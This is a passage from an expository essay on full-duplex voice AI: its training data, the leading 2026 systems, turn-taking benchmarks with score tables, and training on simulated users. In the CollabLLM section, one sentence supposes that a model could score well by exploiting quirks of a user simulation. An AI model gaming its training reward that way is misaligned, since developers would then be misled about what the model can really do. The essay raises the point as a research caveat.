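Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026) got around this in *DuplexChat* by selecting two-speaker stretches of podcasts and using software to put each voice on its own track. This gave them 282,634 hours of English and 132,723 hours of Japanese. The English part is about 141 times the size of Fisher and, at Levinson's rate, would contain more than 12 million repairs. The true number is probably lower, since podcasts are often edited and the speakers want to sound fluent.

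Podcast guests respond to a host, much as the pedestrians in ETH and UCY respond to other pedestrians, and a larger supply of recordings doesn't change that. *DuplexGen* (2026) argues that models trained only on people talking to each other may learn general timing but miss what people expect in a particular situation. Someone dictating a shopping list to an assistant, for example, may want it to stay quiet through pauses that a friend would fill.

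### The leading systems of 2026

Full-duplex speech is now an ordinary consumer product. In April, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the Doubao assistant, announced its Seeduplex model in *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (ByteDance Seed, 2026). In July, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's voice mode around GPT-Live, a full-duplex model. According to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026), the model decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt, and passes harder questions to a larger model while it keeps the conversation going.

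Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a third system, TML-Interaction-Small, which alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and producing 200 milliseconds of output. The company expects interaction to improve with larger models and more data, as other abilities have, and expects hand-built turn detectors to fall behind.

These systems cannot show how far recordings alone can go, because their makers disclose too little about the training. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists public data, data from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Some of that could be recordings of people talking to earlier versions of ChatGPT, which would show how people respond to a machine.

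### Tests with a recorded user

*Talking Turns* (2025) judged spoken dialogue systems against human timing. The researchers trained a model on conversations between people to predict events such as a change of speaker, then used it to evaluate the systems in a user study. The systems sometimes failed to speak up when they should have, interrupted too aggressively and rarely encouraged the other speaker. The researchers also tested several models on excerpts from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls, and found much room for improvement in predicting what the callers would do.

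A judge of this kind measures how closely a system resembles people talking to each other. Even if users want a voice assistant to leave longer pauses than a friend would, the judge will give a lower score to an assistant that does.

Full-Duplex-Bench, which Lin and colleagues began in 2025, plays recorded speech to a model and checks when it responds. The first version has 727 clips, just over half of them from real conversations, and covers pauses, encouragements, turn-taking and interruptions. Version 1.5 has 499 synthetic clips in which someone speaks while the model is speaking. The speaker may be interrupting, encouraging the model, talking to somebody else or merely audible in the background. Thinking Machines published these results for its own model and several others, all in their fast settings:

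| System | Delay before replying (version 1) | Score with overlapping speech (version 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 seconds | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0.57 seconds | 54.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 seconds | 48.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0 | 1.18 seconds | 46.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 2.14 seconds | 39.0 |

The best delay is about twice the typical gap between human speakers. GPT-Live came later and is not in the table, but OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that it scores 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench.

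*TurnBench* (2026) compares 14 systems and criticises benchmarks for each using their own definitions of interruptions and encouragements rather than definitions from conversation analysis. A more basic limit is that the clips are log replay, so when the model cuts a user off, the user cannot stop, raise their voice or give up on the sentence.

### The right moment and the right response

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates separately whether a speech model acts at the right moment and whether it behaves suitably afterwards. It tests 14 models on up to 4,691 short cases from casual conversation, meetings, customer service and interviews. Each case calls for one of eight actions, such as waiting through a pause or stopping when the user interrupts. Fixed rules check the timing, and if it is right, the language model GPT-5.4 judges what the speech model does next.

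For four of the actions, including waiting and taking a turn, the researchers played a recording. The other four depend on what the model is doing, since nobody can interrupt a silent model. For these, GPT-5.4 followed the model's speech and chose when to play a recorded remark, so the remark's timing responded to the model but its wording was fixed.

The table compares Moshi with a commercial model from 2026. The follow-through figures count only the cases in which the timing was right.

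| What the situation calls for | Moshi: timing | Moshi: follow-through | GPT-Realtime-2.1: timing | GPT-Realtime-2.1: follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait while the user holds the floor | 82.2% | 45.6% | 99.8% | 95.7% |
| Take a turn | 36.2% | 19.4% | 27.5% | 83.0% |
| Stop when interrupted | 98.0% | 70.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Keep talking through a user's remark | 46.8% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 39.3% |
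| Resume after an interruption | 61.1% | 28.0% | 77.7% | 90.3% |
| Interrupt the user | 67.5% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

Stopping is nearly solved, with all ten models tested on it scoring above 94 per cent. Newer models are also much better at giving a suitable answer once it is their turn. Starting a turn at the right moment is still difficult. Across all the models, the success rate was 60.9 per cent for delayed starts, 8.0 per cent for immediate starts and 20.9 per cent for starts with a slight overlap. People manage the last two by predicting when the other speaker's turn will end. The models seem to have learned one habitual delay instead of adjusting their timing to the conversation.

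A user may barely notice a slightly late reply, so these low scores partly measure distance from human timing. The results for keeping the floor are more serious. When a user's remark meant that the answer should be shorter or simpler, the models usually kept talking, which was correct, but in those cases they shortened the answer only 4.5 per cent of the time and simplified it only 5.7 per cent of the time. Sacks and colleagues argued that listeners help determine how long a turn lasts, but these models mostly continued as before after the listener spoke.

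Targeted training can help a model produce encouragements at the right moment. The four commercial models did so in at most 3.8 per cent of cases, while Raon-SpeechChat, an open model with a special output for encouragements, did so in 31.0 per cent. Encouragements are common in recorded talk, as Meyer's German conversations showed, so a model can evidently train on many examples and still not produce them when it should.

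GPT-5.4 wrote the test's synthetic dialogues, timed the remarks and judged the follow-through, so any systematic error in how it handles conversation could affect all three. The 14 models do not include GPT-Live, Seeduplex or TML-Interaction-Small, so the results may understate what the best systems can now do.

### A partner who can answer back

Full-Duplex-Bench version 2 replaces the recording with GPT-Realtime, which plays the user in a live conversation. *Instruct-FD* (2026) points out that this makes results harder to reproduce and limits the test to what the examiner model can do. An examiner with poor timing could make a good model look clumsy, and a later model from the same family as GPT-Realtime took its turn at the right moment in barely a quarter of Dong and colleagues' cases.

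*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) tests two full-duplex models at once. They talk to each other with assigned roles and goals that may conflict, and an outside judge scores both from the recording. The researchers found that each model's behaviour continually changed how its partner behaved, so a model's score depends on its partner, as the theory of Markov games would predict. As in self-play, the two models might also coordinate through habits that would puzzle a person.

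*M3-DuplexBench* (2026) checks for covariate shift more directly. Its main test uses multi-turn conversations in English and Japanese. An optional setting gives the model a reference version of the earlier conversation, to show how sensitive it is to the history and to a mismatch between that history and its own behaviour. The reference history's effect on timing and content differed between models, so a model that scores well with it may not cope with a conversation it has shaped itself.

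OpenAI tested GPT-Live on real conversations before users could hear it. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes sending a small share of live voice traffic to both the old system and the new one, while users heard only the old one. This exposed overloaded components, delays to distant regions and faults that appeared only in long sessions. It could not show how people would respond to GPT-Live, because they were responding to the old system. That did not matter for testing servers, but a test of conversation run this way would have the same limitation as replaying logs.

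### Checking understanding

A system with perfect timing can still misunderstand. People guard against this with *grounding acts*, such as asking what someone meant or confirming that they have understood. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues gave text models the beginning of real conversations and had them write the next turn. On average, the models' turns were 77.5 per cent less likely to contain a grounding act than the original human turns.

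They also found that training on human preferences made grounding acts rarer. One likely reason is that raters compare single replies, so a confident answer may look better than a question, even if the question would have led to a better answer two turns later. More ratings of the same kind would not correct this, because the value of a question depends on how the other person responds.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much guessing hurts performance. They took tasks that models could do from one complete instruction, such as writing code, and split each instruction into pieces. A simulated user then revealed one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell by 39 per cent. Performance fell only slightly when the models got all the pieces in a single message, so the split wording did not cause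 most of the drop.

The models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to them. Their best attempts were only moderately worse than before, but the difference between good and bad attempts more than doubled. The errors compound as they did for the cloned car. A person would often object and stop the drift, but the simulated user did not, so the experiment probably exaggerates how often such conversations end badly.

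All 15 models are now old, so the 39 per cent figure should not be applied to current ones. A newer test, Audio MultiChallenge, measures how well models follow instructions in spoken conversations of several turns. In the results Thinking Machines published, GPT-Realtime-2.0 scored 37.6 per cent with minimal reasoning and 48.5 per cent with the most, while its predecessor scored 34.7 per cent. Models are improving and extra reasoning helps, but the results include no single-turn scores for comparison, so they do not show whether the gap Laban and colleagues found has closed.

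### Practising on simulated users

If single replies are the wrong thing to reward, an engineer can reward conversations. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) did this in *CollabLLM*. Given a conversation so far, h, and a possible reply, y, their method has a simulated user continue the conversation several times. The value of the reply is the average score of the conversations that follow:

value(y | h) = E[R(h, y, everything said afterwards)]

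R rewards task success and engagement with the user, and penalizes length. A clarifying question receives no reward by itself, but it gets a high value if the simulated user's answer leads to a better result. The model is then trained to prefer high-value replies.

On writing, coding and mathematics tasks with simulated users, the trained models did 18.5 per cent better than the comparison models on average, and language-model judges rated them 46.3 per cent more interactive. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with the system's help, satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and time spent fell by 10.4 per cent. The gains with real people matter most, because a model could do well with simulated users by exploiting quirks of the simulation. They are also consistent with the Overcooked results, where practice with clones helped.

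Researchers have begun to train speech models with similar methods. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model produce several continuations for each window of a conversation and trains it on their rewards, so that it learns when to start speaking, pause or stop. This exposes the model to its own timing errors, but the model can learn how a user would react to them only if the user's side of the window also responds to the model.

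### What conversation analysts make of the data

Conversation analysts have long warned that acted talk differs from real talk. In *The (In)Authenticity of Simulated Talk*, the social psychologist Elizabeth Stokoe (2013) compared British police interviews with suspects to training exercises in which actors played the suspects. Officers did many of the same things in both, but more elaborately and explicitly in the exercises, so that assessors would notice. Stokoe concluded that a good performance in role-play may not carry over to a real interview.

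Her finding applies all too well to scripted dialogues that contain encouragements because somebody asked for many of them. The same worry applies to tests, since all the clips in Full-Duplex-Bench version 1.5 and 46 per cent of Dong and colleagues' cases are synthetic. An interruption written to be recognisable as one may be easier to handle than the half-started objections of real talk. Synthetic speech can supply events missing from the recordings, but only as its writers imagine them.

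In *The Timing Bottleneck*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) tested five commercial speech-recognition systems on natural conversation in six languages. Error rates were very high, particularly where speakers overlapped, and the systems often missed the small words that do much to keep a conversation on track.

Full-duplex models avoid part of this problem by taking in sound directly, and speech recognition has improved since 2023. But Kyutai used a recognition program to transcribe Moshi's 7 million hours of training audio, so errors of this kind can still enter the data. GPT-Live's written record is also selective. Uberti and Malkani explain that a server divides the continuous speech into messages, and that a brief "mm hmm" from the assistant doesn't have to become a separate message. If the next model were trained on such transcripts, its training data would lack some of the behaviour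 that distinguishes a full-duplex model from its predecessors.

### Scale and live use

In OpenAI's matched conversations of five to ten minutes, participants strongly preferred GPT-Live to the earlier voice mode, including for turn-taking and interruptions. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less often than previous turn-based systems. Both companies have a product to sell and were comparing GPT-Live with rigid predecessors, but their comparisons involved live speakers who could interrupt and be misunderstood. The results rule out any strong claim that machines cannot learn to manage a conversation.

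Larger models and larger collections of speech are the most likely explanation for general competence, such as waiting through a pause and answering sensibly after an interruption. The case for training through interaction is strongest when the right action depends on how the other person will react, as when deciding whether to ask a question or cut an answer short. *CollabLLM* provides the clearest support, because its improvement came from rewarding what happened later in the conversation. For speech, nobody has yet published a comparison that separates the effects of scale and interaction by training the same model either on more recordings or on more of its own conversations.

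The way callers speak is changing as well. Yelp, which uses GPT-Live to answer calls to businesses, told OpenAI that people now speak to it in fuller, more natural sentences. This is one customer's impression, but it is what we would expect if callers had been shortening their sentences to suit older machines. Recordings of calls to those machines, however many there are, show how people talk to a system they no longer have to use.
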